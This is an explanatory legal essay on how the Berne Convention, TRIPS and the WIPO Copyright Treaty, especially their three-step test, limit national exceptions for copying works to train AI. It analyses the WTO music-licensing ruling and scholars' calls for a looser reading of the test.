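# How international trade and copyright treaties constrain national rules on AI training

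## The treaties, the national rules and the copies made in training

Developers train generative AI, which produces text, pictures, music or code on request, by running software over very large collections of existing material. Copyright protects much of that material, and developers must copy a work before they can run software over it. National laws differ on whether this copying needs the copyright owner's permission. Japan broadly allows it without permission, the European Union allows it unless the owner objects, and the United Kingdom has an exception only for non-commercial research. Countries that belong to the copyright and trade treaties must protect authors from other member countries, and the treaties limit the exceptions they may make to that protection. The most recent of the three main treaties dates from 1996, so none contains a rule written with AI training in mind, and governments,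 courts and scholars have to work out how the existing wording applies.

### Three treaties and a floor

The oldest of the three is the Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works, concluded in 1886. According to the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, it was completed or revised at several later conferences, the last in Paris in 1971. The later treaties incorporate the Paris version. The Convention covers books, music, films, photographs, drawings, maps and nearly everything else in the literary, scientific and artistic domain. It does not cover news of the day or mere facts.

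Suppose a French novelist first publishes a book in Paris. Article 5 of the Berne Convention gives the novelist two sets of rights in Japan. The first is whatever rights Japanese law grants to Japanese authors, a principle called national treatment. The second is the rights granted by the Convention itself, which Japan must give the novelist even if it gives its own authors less. Lawyers call this second set a minimum standard, since each country may give foreign authors more protection but not less. The most important of these minimum rights for AI training is in Article 9(1), which gives authors the exclusive right to authorise the reproduction of their works "in any manner or form". Article 5 also forbids countries to make these rights depend on formalities such as registration.

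The Convention's minimum standards protect only foreign works. Article 5(3) leaves protection in a work's country of origin to domestic law, so the Convention does not limit how France treats the French novelist's book within France. A government could therefore open its own authors' works to AI training without breaching the Convention, as long as it did not open foreign works too. It seems unlikely that a government would want to, because training collections mix works from everywhere and such a law would leave the country's own writers worse off than foreigners. In practice, countries tend to give all works the level of protection that the treaties require for foreign ones.

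The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is an annex to the 1994 agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article 9(1) of TRIPS requires WTO members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the Berne Convention and its Appendix, but TRIPS creates no rights or obligations concerning moral rights, such as an author's right to claim authorship and to object to derogatory changes to the work. A state that joins the WTO must therefore follow Berne's substantive rules even if it never joined Berne, and another member can bring a breach of those rules before the WTO as a trade dispute. The WTO has 166 members, according to Wolters Kluwer's 2026 commentary *From TRIPS to Training Data*.

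TRIPS also sets minimum standards, and Article 1(1) allows members to give more protection but does not require it. Two of its additions to Berne bear on AI. Article 10 protects computer programs as literary works, so the code in a training collection falls under the same rules as the novels. Article 9(2) limits copyright to expression and excludes ideas, procedures, methods of operation and mathematical concepts. Developers can cite this limit to argue that a model takes only unprotected regularities from its training works. The argument is stronger for what the model retains than for the copies a developer makes to train it, which contain the full expression.

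The third treaty, the WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT), adapts Berne to digital networks. Its parties must likewise comply with Articles 1 to 21 of Berne, and they must grant further rights, including control over making works available online on demand. The diplomatic conference attached "agreed statements" to particular articles (WIPO, 1996), and the one on Article 1(4) is the most important for training. Under that statement, the reproduction right and its exceptions apply fully in the digital environment, and storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction within the meaning of Berne.

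### The three-step test

If every stored copy is a reproduction, a country that wants to allow training without permission needs an exception to authors' exclusive right over reproductions. All three treaties permit exceptions under nearly the same conditions, known together as the three-step test. An exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work (roughly, the ways in which owners ordinarily earn money from it), and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the person whom copyright protects. An exception that fails any one of these conditions breaches the treaty. The WTO has interpreted the TRIPS version in only one ruling, from 2000, which concerned music played in bars and shops.

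The test first appeared in Berne, in the Stockholm revision of 1967, and the later treaties copied it with changes.

| Provision | Rights covered | Whose interests count | Particular feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berne, Article 9(2) | Reproduction only | The author | Leaves it to national law to permit copying, on the stated conditions |
| TRIPS, Article 13 | All exclusive rights in copyright | The right holder | Obliges members to confine their exceptions |
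| WCT, Article 10 | The WCT's own rights (paragraph 1) and Berne rights (paragraph 2) | The author | Carries an agreed statement on digital exceptions |

A country that belongs to Berne, TRIPS and the WCT has to satisfy each treaty's version of the three-step test when it exempts the copying of a book, because TRIPS and the WCT both preserve existing obligations under Berne. This usually makes little difference, but one variation in wording could matter. TRIPS protects the "right holder", while Berne and the WCT protect the "author". The right holder is often a publisher, so a scheme that paid publishers well and writers nothing would be easier to justify under TRIPS than under Berne.

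The agreed statement to WCT Article 10 is the closest the treaties come to guidance on new technology. It allows countries to carry their existing exceptions into the digital environment and to devise new ones that suit it, which helps a government defending an exception for training. It also states that Article 10(2) neither reduces nor extends the scope of the exceptions that Berne permits, which helps a challenger, because an exception that was too wide for Berne is still too wide.

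A country that exempts training on recorded music has to check its law against two sets of limits, because a recorded song contains both a composition and a sound recording. The composition falls under the provisions above, while the recording falls under Article 14 of TRIPS, which gives record producers their own right over reproduction. Article 14 allows exceptions to that right as far as the Rome Convention, an older treaty on performers, record producers and broadcasters, permits them.

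### The copies made in training

"Training" loosely refers to a process with many stages, and developers make different copies at different stages. A study on reforming Singapore's copyright exception (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026) divides model development into data collection, cleaning and pre-processing, pre-training, fine-tuning, alignment and safety training, and evaluation.

Developers first collect material, commonly by web scraping, in which a program automatically visits pages and downloads what it finds. They add libraries of books, images or recordings from other sources. A developer can collect nearly all the available material of a given kind. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) quotes a court filing in which the music company Suno described its training data as essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. Each download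 puts a whole copy of a work on the developer's storage. This copy is the easiest in the process to classify, because the WCT's agreed statement describes it almost exactly.

Next the developer cleans the material with software that removes duplicates, strips menus and advertisements from web pages and discards poor-quality files. For a language model, the software also converts the text into tokens, short fragments that the model handles as numbers. These steps typically write new versions of the works to disk, and a developer may keep them for years to train later models. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, took the view in a 2025 report that discarding the data after training does not alter the infringement analysis, according to a law firm's summary, Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial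 Intelligence* (2025).

In pre-training, the long phase in which a model acquires its general abilities, software loads the stored collection into processor memory one batch at a time. A language model predicts each next token in the batch, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The next batch then replaces that one, so a copy in memory may last only moments. The agreed statement refers to "storage" and sets no minimum duration, so its wording does not settle whether a copy this brief counts as a reproduction. Fine-tuning and alignment training, which shape the model for particular tasks and standards of behaviour, generally repeat this cycle on smaller collections.

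Training produces a file of weights, often many billions of numbers. Nobody can open the file and read the training works, but models memorise some of what they train on, and a user can sometimes get a passage or an image back nearly intact. Stober and Dornis treat memorisation as a separate copyright problem, one that arises whether or not an exception covers the training itself. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training* explains that the Copyright Office's report also considers whether models themselves, as well as the act of training them, may involve prima facie infringement, meaning infringement unless the developer has a defence. If the weights contain a copy of a work, anyone who duplicates or distributes the model also copies the work, and an exception for analysing works may not cover that copying.

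The last phase to consider is output, which *Copyright and AI training* (De la Vega, 2026) separates from the input phase. Most laws on training deal only with inputs. An output that repeats a protected passage raises an ordinary question of infringement. An output that copies no particular work but competes with many is a harder case, because the treaties restrict exceptions according to their effect on the exploitation of works, and a copyright owner may argue that the copies made in training made that competition possible.

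### Four designs of national law

A legislature that wants to regulate these copies can choose among four basic designs. Under an open exception, developers may train on protected works without permission or payment, and owners cannot refuse. Under an opt-out exception, developers may train on a work unless its owner has reserved it. Under a paid exception, developers do not need the owner's permission but must pay, either through a statutory licence, in which the law grants permission and provides for a price, or through a levy that a collecting body shares out among owners. Under a permission rule, developers must negotiate a licence with the owner.

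Only the first three have to pass the three-step test, because a permission rule makes no exception to the reproduction right. The treaties set minimum protections, so a country cannot fall short of them by giving authors full control over training.

The United Kingdom has a permission rule for commercial developers. Its statute exempts computational analysis of lawfully accessed works only for non-commercial research, and Stober and Dornis report that lawyers generally read this exemption as excluding commercial mining. In a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament proposed a mandatory register of works used in training, backed by compulsory remuneration.

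#### Japan and Singapore

Japan's Article 30-4 is the best-known open exception. In the March 2026 translation by Japan's Copyright Research and Information Center (CRIC), it permits any exploitation of a work, to the extent necessary, where the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, and it lists data analysis as an example. The legislature adopted the provision in 2018, and according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, a journal article on the reform, it covers commercial text and data mining. However, the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, a phrase that closely follows the third step of the treaty test. Stober and Dornis describe the exception's reach as still debated.

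Singapore reaches a similar result with more conditions. Section 244 of its *Copyright Act 2021* allows anyone to copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program functions. The Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. The developer must have lawful access to the source, which rules out getting round a paywall. The developer may not use the copies for any other purpose, or share them except to verify results or for collaborative research. If the source copy was infringing, the exception generally applies only if the developer did not know this, and for flagrantly infringing websites only if the developer could not reasonably have known. Ratmelia (2022), a librarian at Singapore Management University, adds that commercial use qualifies and that owners cannot exclude the exception by contract. Owners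 who want to keep a work out of training can still put it behind a paywall, so "open" here means only that they have no legal right to refuse.

#### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4, the leading opt-out exception, covers everyone else, including commercial developers. It lets them keep copies for as long as the mining requires, but only where owners have not expressly reserved the use of their works, for instance by machine-readable means for online content.

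The prevailing view in Europe is that the Article 4 exception for text and data mining covers generative AI, but Stober and Dornis disagree. They argue that mining extracts knowledge from data, while generative training aims at a model whose outputs resemble the data. The distinction is real for a finished product but less clear for the training process, which depends on finding patterns in text. De la Vega noted in July 2026 that the EU's Court of Justice had yet to take a position and that a first case, *Like Company v Google*, was pending. If the court sided with Stober and Dornis, commercial developers in the EU would lose the exception for generative training and face something close to a rule requiring permission.

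#### The United States

American law has no exception written for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Of the four designs, American law therefore resembles an open exception when the developer wins and a permission rule when the developer loses.

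Courts have so far divided on whether AI training is fair use. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, contrasts two rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court in California held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points, to develop a rival legal search tool. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed that judgment on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026)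 criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. Ross's product retrieved court opinions and was not a generative model, so other courts could still reach a different result for models that generate text.

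## How the WTO's one ruling on copyright exceptions reads the three-step test

The European Communities (EC), which then represented the EU countries in the WTO, complained to the WTO about a new American law on music in bars and shops. A three-member WTO panel ruled on the complaint in 2000. Its report, *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2000), explains what each step of the test means and applies the steps to two exemptions, only one of which passed.

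### Two exemptions for broadcast music

When a bar plays the radio to its customers, the station has normally paid for the right to broadcast the music, but the Berne Convention treats the bar's use as a separate one. Article 11bis(1)(iii) gives authors the exclusive right to authorise the public communication of a broadcast by loudspeaker, and Article 11(1)(ii) covers transmissions that travel entirely by wire. Composers and publishers usually leave licensing to collecting societies, which charge businesses a fee and share out the proceeds. ASCAP is the largest in the United States, followed by BMI.

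American law had long excused some businesses from paying copyright holders. In 1975 the Supreme Court held in *Twentieth Century Music Corp. v. Aiken* that the owner of a 1,055-square-foot (98-square-metre) fast-food restaurant was not liable for playing a radio through four speakers in the ceiling. Congress then added an exemption to the Copyright Act of 1976, based largely on the facts of that case. The "homestyle" exemption, as it became known, covered businesses that used a single receiver of a kind commonly found in private homes.

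The Fairness in Music Licensing Act of 1998 added a much wider "business" exemption. Shops under 2,000 square feet, and bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet, could play broadcast music free of charge on any equipment. Larger premises could do the same with up to six loudspeakers, no more than four of them in one room, and up to four television screens of limited size. Businesses using the exemption could not charge customers to listen. It covered nearly all the music on radio and television. Both parties to the dispute agreed that this left the homestyle exemption covering only dramatic musical works, such as a broadcast of a whole opera. The EC requested consultations on 26 January 1999, the day the Act came into force.

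The United States accepted that both exemptions affected rights that Berne grants, so the panel had to decide whether Article 13 of TRIPS, the three-step test, excused them. The EC argued that Article 13 applied only to rights that TRIPS had added, not to the older Berne rights that TRIPS incorporates. The panel found no such limit in the article's wording. It also found that Berne's members had agreed in 1948 to allow minor exceptions to rights of public performance, and that TRIPS had incorporated this agreement along with the rights. Such exceptions had to meet the conditions in Article 13, and the United States had to prove that its exemptions did, because the party that relies on an exception bears the burden of proof.

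### Why failing one step is enough

The panel treated the three steps as cumulative because a treaty's interpreter has to give each condition a distinct meaning. If a strong result on one step could make up for failing another, the failed condition would be redundant. Both governments agreed that the steps were cumulative, so the panel didn't hear the argument for weighing them together, which some scholars have since made.

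The panel also drew on the records of the 1967 Stockholm conference, where a committee had explained the test using the example of photocopying. Making a very large number of copies may conflict with a work's normal exploitation, in which case a country cannot permit it at all. Making a rather large number of copies for use in industry may be acceptable if the law provides for fair payment. Making a small number may be allowed without payment, particularly for individual or scientific use. On this reading, payment can help justify an exception only if the exception does not conflict with normal exploitation.

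Under this method, a panel can stop as soon as an exception fails a step. This panel applied all three steps to the business exemption, even though the exemption failed the first, to resolve the parties' main arguments.

### Certain special cases

The panel started with dictionary definitions to interpret the phrase "certain special cases". It read "certain" to mean that the law must define the exception clearly, although it need not identify every situation where the exception might apply. It read "special" to mean that the exception must also be narrow, in both a quantitative and a qualitative sense.

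The EC also wanted to require that an exception serve a legitimate public purpose. The United States replied that its purpose was to help small businesses and that other countries had no standing to judge it. The panel agreed that the wording did not require it to judge whether a policy was legitimate. It would consider the stated purpose only as evidence of how wide lawmakers meant the exception to be. This was not entirely consistent, since it had just written that "special" suggests "an exceptional or distinctive objective". A government can cite the report to show that it need not defend the merits of its policy, but it would be safer if it could name a distinctive aim.

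Nobody disputed that the business exemption was clearly defined, since it relied on measurable limits such as floor area and the number of loudspeakers. The two sides disagreed about how widely it applied, and both relied on two surveys. The Congressional Research Service made estimates in 1995 using the slightly lower size limits then under discussion. Dun & Bradstreet, a data company, updated them in 1999 at ASCAP's request, using the limits that Congress enacted.

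| Type of business | No larger than Aiken's restaurant (1995 estimate) | Within the limits discussed in 1995 | Within the limits enacted in 1998 (1999 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and other eating places | 16% | 65.2% | 70% |
| Bars and other drinking places | 13.5% | 71.8% | 73% |
| Shops | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The United States argued that these percentages were too high, because many of the businesses played no music, played only recordings, or would switch the radio off if they had to pay. The panel refused to subtract those businesses. It held that the number of potential users matters at this step, because any business within the limits could start playing the radio for free at any time. It also consulted the preparatory papers for the 1948 conference that had created the loudspeaker right, which listed restaurants and tea rooms among the places the right was meant to reach.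 The panel could not see how an exemption covering a major part of those users could be a special case, so the business exemption failed.

The panel accepted the homestyle exemption. The EC had objected that the exemption's wording was vague, since home equipment improves over time and American courts had weighed as many as eight factors to decide who qualified. The panel replied that the courts had applied the exemption consistently enough since 1976, and that a country need not specify equipment in great technical detail. An exception that gives judges discretion can therefore be "certain" if their decisions keep it within known bounds.

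The report sets no percentage at which an exception stops being special. The panel accepted shares of 13.5 to 18 per cent and rejected shares of 45 to 73 per cent, but the lower range is not necessarily a safe level, because the panel also relied on the limits to home equipment and to dramatic works. Those limits made the homestyle exemption much narrower in practice than the floor areas alone suggest.

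### Normal exploitation

The panel defined exploitation as copyright owners' use of their exclusive rights to extract economic value from a work. "Normal" exploitation must be less than the full use of every right, because otherwise no exception could pass the test. The panel found two meanings in the word "normal" and decided to give effect to both.

One meaning is empirical and concerns what owners usually do. Here the panel accepted an American proposal to ask whether an exemption closes off a part of the market in which owners would ordinarily expect to earn money. The other meaning is normative and concerns what owners ought to be able to do as markets and technology change. For this the panel drew on a study group that had prepared the 1967 conference. The group had wanted to reserve to authors all forms of exploitation that had, or were likely to acquire, "considerable economic or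 practical importance". The panel therefore counted existing markets and also future ones whose growth was reasonably likely and plausible. It considered only market and technological conditions at the time or in the near future, and said it did not wish to speculate further ahead.

The panel built its test from these two meanings. An exception conflicts with normal exploitation if the uses it permits "enter into economic competition" with the ways owners normally earn money from the right in question, and thereby deprive them of "significant or tangible commercial gains". The EC had proposed a stricter test, under which every use that brought the user an economic benefit would count as normal exploitation. The panel thought this would rule out almost every exception. Under the panel's test, a commercial user can benefit from an exception without automatically causing a conflict.

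The United States also asked the panel to look at a work's earnings as a whole, arguing that composers earn most of their broadcasting income from the stations and that the fees from bars are secondary. The panel rejected this and assessed each exclusive right separately. Different people may own different rights in the same song, and a large income from one right does not justify a law that prevents owners from exploiting another.

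The most important argument for later cases concerned licensing practice. The United States estimated that about 74 per cent of restaurants played music, but that the collecting societies had licensed only 10.5 or 19 per cent of restaurants, depending on the estimate. It argued that owners could not have expected to earn much from the rest. The panel accepted that licensing had been low but gave this little weight. Owners cannot license a use that the law has exempted, so the absence of licences does not show that licensing would be abnormal. The same is true where owners lack an affordable way to enforce their rights. If past practice were decisive, a country could justify almost any exception by citing the lack of a market that its own law had prevented.

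The panel gave a similar answer when the United States raised a private agreement. In 1995 the collecting societies had agreed to let small members of a trade association, the NLBA, play broadcast music for 30 dollars a year. The United States pointed out that the terms were close to those of the business exemption. The panel replied that owners can renegotiate or end an agreement, whereas a statute takes the decision away from them.

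The panel decided this step on the coverage figures too. Most bars and restaurants and nearly half of all shops could use the exemption, so it removed a major potential source of royalties. It also threatened income from recorded music, for which businesses still had to pay. A restaurant could save money by replacing its CDs with the radio, and the societies might have to cut their fees for recordings to prevent this. The panel concluded that the business exemption conflicted with normal exploitation.

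The evidence was more favorable to the homestyle exemption. Neither side could show that anyone, in the United States or elsewhere, licensed bars or shops to play broadcasts of whole operas or musicals, and the panel saw no prospect that such licensing would become important. The exemption therefore did not compete with any existing or likely market.

### Unreasonable prejudice

Every exception harms copyright owners to some degree, so the last step prohibits only unreasonable harm to their legitimate interests. The panel held that harm is unreasonable if an exception "causes or has the potential to cause an unreasonable loss of income". Potential losses therefore count, but the panel's definition of "unreasonable" repeats the word itself and gives no threshold.

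The panel counted potential losses as well as actual ones because otherwise a government could exempt almost any use of a newly created right, as long as it acted before owners had set up a system for collecting fees. The panel also counted losses to owners from every country, not only to Europeans, because Article 13 refers simply to "the right holder".

The United States estimated that the business exemption cost European owners between $294,113 and $586,332 a year in payments from ASCAP, plus $122,000 from BMI. The EC estimated the annual loss to all owners at $53.65 million. Part of the gap arises because the American figure covers only Europeans, who, by the United States' estimate, received between 5 and 13.7 per cent of the two societies' domestic payments. Applying that range to the EC's total gives a European loss of roughly $2.7 to $7.4 million, still several times the American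 figure.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the method. The United States started with the money the societies had actually paid out and narrowed it to the part that came from exempted businesses playing the radio. The EC started with the number of businesses within the size limits, assumed that 30.5 per cent of them played the radio, and applied the lowest standard fee to each. Its method included businesses that had never paid, but it unrealistically assumed that every business liable to pay would do so.

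The panel found both calculations relevant but adopted neither. It gave more weight to potential income than the United States had, then decided the point on the burden of proof, finding that the United States had not shown that the prejudice was reasonable. This is a weaker finding than one that the loss was unreasonable, but it means that a government defending an exception needs evidence about its economic effects, because uncertainty counts against the government. The homestyle exemption passed this step as well, since the small businesses it covered had never been a significant source of fees and the EC did not explicitly claim that the amended version caused any harm.

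### The sister test for patents

Another WTO panel had interpreted the patent version of the test a few months earlier, in a dispute about medicines. Article 30 of TRIPS allows exceptions to patent rights if they are limited, do not unreasonably conflict with the patent's normal exploitation, and do not unreasonably prejudice the patent owner's legitimate interests, "taking account of the legitimate interests of third parties". WIPO describes this test as similar but not identical to the copyright versions. It is more flexible because it forbids only unreasonable conflicts with normal exploitation and expressly includes the interests of third parties.

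The WTO's *Canada – Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products* (2000) covers the EC's challenge to two exceptions in Canadian law. The regulatory review exception let makers of generic drugs use a patented medicine during the patent's life to get marketing approval for their own versions. According to Canada, developing a generic drug and getting it approved took three to six and a half years. Without the exception, the patent owner could have kept competitors out for up to six and a half years after the patent expired. The stockpiling exception let the same companies make and store their drugs during the patent's last six months, to sell once it expired.

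The panel upheld Canada's regulatory review exception but rejected its stockpiling exception, according to *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products* (2020), a summary by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The stockpiling exception failed the first condition because it was not "limited", so the panel did not consider the other two. The United States, a third party in the case, had argued that the stockpiling exception removed two of a patent owner's five exclusive rights, making and using the product, for as long as it applied.

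The regulatory review exception passed the earlier conditions, so the panel had to decide what makes an interest "legitimate" under the last one. It held that an interest is legitimate if public policies or other social norms support it, and that a legal right alone is not enough. The EC had argued that patent owners lose years of sales while they wait for approval of their own drugs, and that a similar delay for their competitors would be fair compensation. The panel did not consider this claim widely enough recognised to count as a legitimate interest.

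The copyright panel cited this decision, which the WTO's members had adopted on 7 April 2000. It agreed that "legitimate" has a normative sense as well as a legal one, and that owners' interests may extend beyond money. But neither government in the music case disputed that owners have a legitimate interest in earning income from their rights, so the panel measured that interest by its economic value. It called this approach incomplete. It also noted that Article 13, unlike Article 30, does not mention third parties. A government defending a copyright exception can therefore use the normative sense to question whether a particular interest deserves protection, but it has less support in the text for weighing the public's interests against the owner's.

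### The authority of a panel report

Panel reports do not bind later panels. The WTO's Appellate Body, which was set up to hear appeals from panels, said in *Japan – Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* (1996) that an adopted report binds only the parties, and only for the dispute it resolves. It added that adopted reports create "legitimate expectations" among members and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. An interpretation that is authoritative for all members requires a three-fourths majority in the WTO's Ministerial Conference or General Council.

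Adoption is also weak evidence that other countries agree with a panel's reasoning, because WTO members adopt a report unless a party appeals or all of them agree not to. According to the later arbitration award in the case, the WTO's *United States – Section 110(5)* (2017), members adopted the music report on 27 July 2000, and the United States announced the next month that it would comply.

The Appellate Body has claimed more authority for its own rulings, holding in a dispute about Mexican steel that panels are not free to disregard its legal interpretations. *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019), a commentary from Regulating for Globalization, criticises this step as lacking any mandate from the members. The United States has objected that the Appellate Body was turning its decisions into binding precedent. Bacchus and Lester (2020) disagree, and argue that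 its past reasoning creates expectations only informally. A later panel, in a dispute between Korea and the United States quoted in *There is not a system of precedent within the WTO dispute settlement* (2011), also held that panels are not bound. Even on the stronger view, the music report would not have this authority, because the Appellate Body never reviewed it.

A panel judging an exception for AI training would therefore have to consider the music report but could depart from it. One ground for doing so is that the earlier panel ruled on the public communication of music, whereas training mainly involves reproduction. That panel was itself cautious about carrying the meaning of "special" from one right to the other. But it saw no need for a substantially different standard of unreasonable prejudice for reproduction, performance and broadcasting.

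## Scholars' rereadings of the test and their legal weight

The music ruling does not bind later panels, and many copyright scholars think the panel read the three-step test too strictly. Some want tribunals to weigh the steps together, so that an exception could do poorly on one step and still pass. Others stress that the test permits exceptions as well as limiting them, and still others would start with the step on unreasonable prejudice. All of these proposals would help a government defend an exception for AI training, but some fit the treaties' wording better than others.

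### The Max Planck declaration

The best-known proposal is the 2008 declaration *A Balanced Interpretation of the “Three-Step Test” in Copyright Law*. The scholars Christophe Geiger, Reto Hilty, Jonathan Griffiths and Uma Suthersanen coordinated it, and another 26 experts, nearly all based in Europe, were its first signatories. They presented it at a Munich conference hosted by the Max Planck Institute, a German research centre for intellectual property law, as Ermert reported for the news service Intellectual Property Watch.

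The signatories accept that the test has stopped countries from making exceptions too wide, but they object that no matching rule stops countries from making them too narrow. In *Towards a Balanced Interpretation of the “Three-Step Test” in Copyright Law*, Geiger, Griffiths and Hilty add that the panel concentrated on owners' income and left governments little room to consider competing interests, such as access to information. They also worry that this approach overlooks authors and performers, whose interests can differ from those of the companies that hold the rights.

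The declaration's central point is that a tribunal should consider the three steps "together and as a whole". No step has priority, so a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. Geiger, Griffiths and Hilty explain that no single step should be a "show-stopper".

The declaration also loosens each step of the test. On its reading, a legislature may adopt an open-ended exception as long as people can reasonably foresee its scope. An exception does not conflict with normal exploitation if it rests on important competing considerations or counters unreasonable restraints on competition, particularly where owners receive adequate compensation. That compensation may be below the market rate if authors still have enough incentive to create, or if other people's interests justify the difference. Tribunals should also respect the interests of third parties, including fundamental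 rights, competition and scientific progress.

A government could rely on these looser definitions without accepting the central point. If a strong public interest means that an exception does not conflict with normal exploitation, the government does not need to argue that the exception is allowed despite a conflict. All three conditions would still apply, and the dispute would be about what "normal" means.

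The point about third parties is harder to reconcile with the text, because only the patent version of the test mentions them. The signatories acknowledge this and call it "an omission that must be addressed by the judiciary", which amounts to asking judges to add words the treaty's drafters left out.

### The test as a permission, and the test in reverse

In *The Three-Step Test Revisited* (2013), Geiger, Gervais and Senftleben argue that the test allows countries to design exceptions for their own needs and does not rule out flexible laws under which courts decide case by case which uses are permitted. They also see parallels between the test's conditions and the factors in American fair use.

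Geiger, Gervais and Senftleben (2015) base part of their argument in *Understanding the "three-step test"* on history. They explain that the 1967 Stockholm conference wrote a general reproduction right into the Berne Convention and therefore needed a general clause on exceptions to it. Article 9(2) of Berne supports them because it leaves it to national legislation "to permit" copying in certain special cases. So does the agreed statement to Article 10 of the WCT, which allows countries to devise new exceptions for the digital environment. Article 13 of TRIPS, the treaty that WTO panels enforce, gives them less support because it requires members to "confine" their exceptions.

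Senftleben argues that EU law has kept only the test's restrictive function. EU directives define exceptions precisely and then require them to satisfy the three steps as well.

The enabling reading, which treats the test as a permission, cannot remove the test's conditions, but it gives a tribunal a reason to favour the exception when the meaning of those conditions is in doubt.

Geiger also proposed, in a 2006 article, that tribunals apply the steps in reverse order. Kur (2009), in *Of Oceans, Islands, and Inland Water*, explains that this is attractive because the tribunal then starts with the step on unreasonable prejudice, which leaves the most room for public policy. At that step, the tribunal has to decide whether an owner's interest is legitimate and whether the harm to it is unreasonable, and it can take account of any payment the owner receives.

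Changing the order of the steps makes no difference by itself if an exception must still pass every one. An exception that conflicts with normal exploitation fails whether the tribunal considers that step first or last. The order matters only if the tribunal's view of the harm influences what it regards as normal exploitation.

Much of the scholarly criticism therefore concerns the word "normal". Quintais (2017), in *Rethinking Normal Exploitation*, traces restrictive interpretations of the whole test to a traditional view of normal exploitation. Kur objects that the panel counted potential as well as actual income, examined each exclusive right separately, and repeated much the same financial calculation at every step. Kur suggests also asking how much exclusivity owners need to prevent the market from failing. Anything between that minimum and full exploitation could then count as normal.

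Senftleben, whom Kur quotes, would find a conflict only where an exception deprives authors of a major source of revenue that is typical for works of that kind. This test could have changed the panel's reasoning in the music case. The panel rejected the American argument that fees from bars were a secondary source of income, but that argument would have been central under Senftleben's test.

### TRIPS's objectives and the plain packaging ruling

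WTO tribunals interpret treaties under the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 31 requires them to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 32, they may use negotiating records as a supplementary source to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

Scholars who favour a looser test find the purpose of TRIPS in its Articles 7 and 8. Under Article 7, intellectual property should promote innovation and spread technology in a way that benefits both society and the economy and supports "a balance of rights and obligations". Article 8 allows members to protect public health, promote the public interest in sectors vital to their development, and prevent owners from abusing their rights. A government could describe AI as a vital sector, but Article 8 covers only measures consistent with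 the rest of TRIPS, so it cannot excuse a breach.

Geiger and Desaunettes-Barbero (2021), in *The Revitalisation of the Object and Purpose of the TRIPS Agreement*, trace both articles to a counterproposal from fourteen developing countries, which wanted to keep control over their own policies. Industrialised countries accepted them as concessions. Geiger and Desaunettes-Barbero argue that WTO tribunals then largely neglected the articles until a dispute over cigarette packets.

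Australia banned logos and other figurative trademarks from tobacco packaging, leaving companies only their brand names in plain type. Article 20 of TRIPS forbids countries to "unjustifiably" encumber the use of a trademark with special requirements. A panel upheld the ban in 2018. According to South Centre (2020), an intergovernmental policy organisation, the panel held that no TRIPS provision can be read in isolation from the rest of the agreement.

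Honduras appealed, arguing that only concerns about the trademark itself could justify such a restriction. In *Australia* (2020), the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, citing Article 8 in finding that public health could justify it too. It also endorsed a principle from the WTO ministers' 2001 Doha Declaration, that every provision of TRIPS should be read in the light of the agreement's objectives and principles. It considered that this principle reflected the ordinary rules of interpretation, so it did not need to settle the declaration's legal status. In *While a major victory for Australia and public health*, the advocacy group KEI criticises the Appellate Body for leaving that question open. The omission matters little for copyright, because the ordinary rules apply to the three-step test whatever the declaration's status.

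The ruling helps the scholars less than it first appears. The word "unjustifiably" allows a government to give its reasons, but the copyright test's condition on normal exploitation contains no such word. The Appellate Body also relied on the principle that different words in a treaty generally have different meanings. It refused to read "unjustifiably" to mean "unnecessarily", and Zhou (2020) notes in *What the WTO Appellate Body decision on plain packaging means* that a panel therefore did not have to consider whether a milder measure was available. The same principle makes it hard to read "unreasonable" into the copyright test's condition on normal exploitation, which lacks the qualification found in the patent test.

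The burden of proof also differs. Article 20 is not an exception to a trademark owner's rights, so Honduras had to prove that the restriction was unjustifiable. Under the three-step test, the country defending its exception must prove that the exception complies. *Plain Packaging* therefore supports using Articles 7 and 8 to choose between plausible meanings of "normal" or "unreasonable", but it does not directly support letting a good result on one step make up for failing another.

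### The case for the strict reading

The strict reading relies on the word "and", which joins the conditions in Article 13 of TRIPS. On this reading, an exception must meet every condition, and meeting one well does not make up for failing another. Kur signed the declaration but accepts that, on the literal text, a conflict with normal exploitation is enough for an exception to fail.

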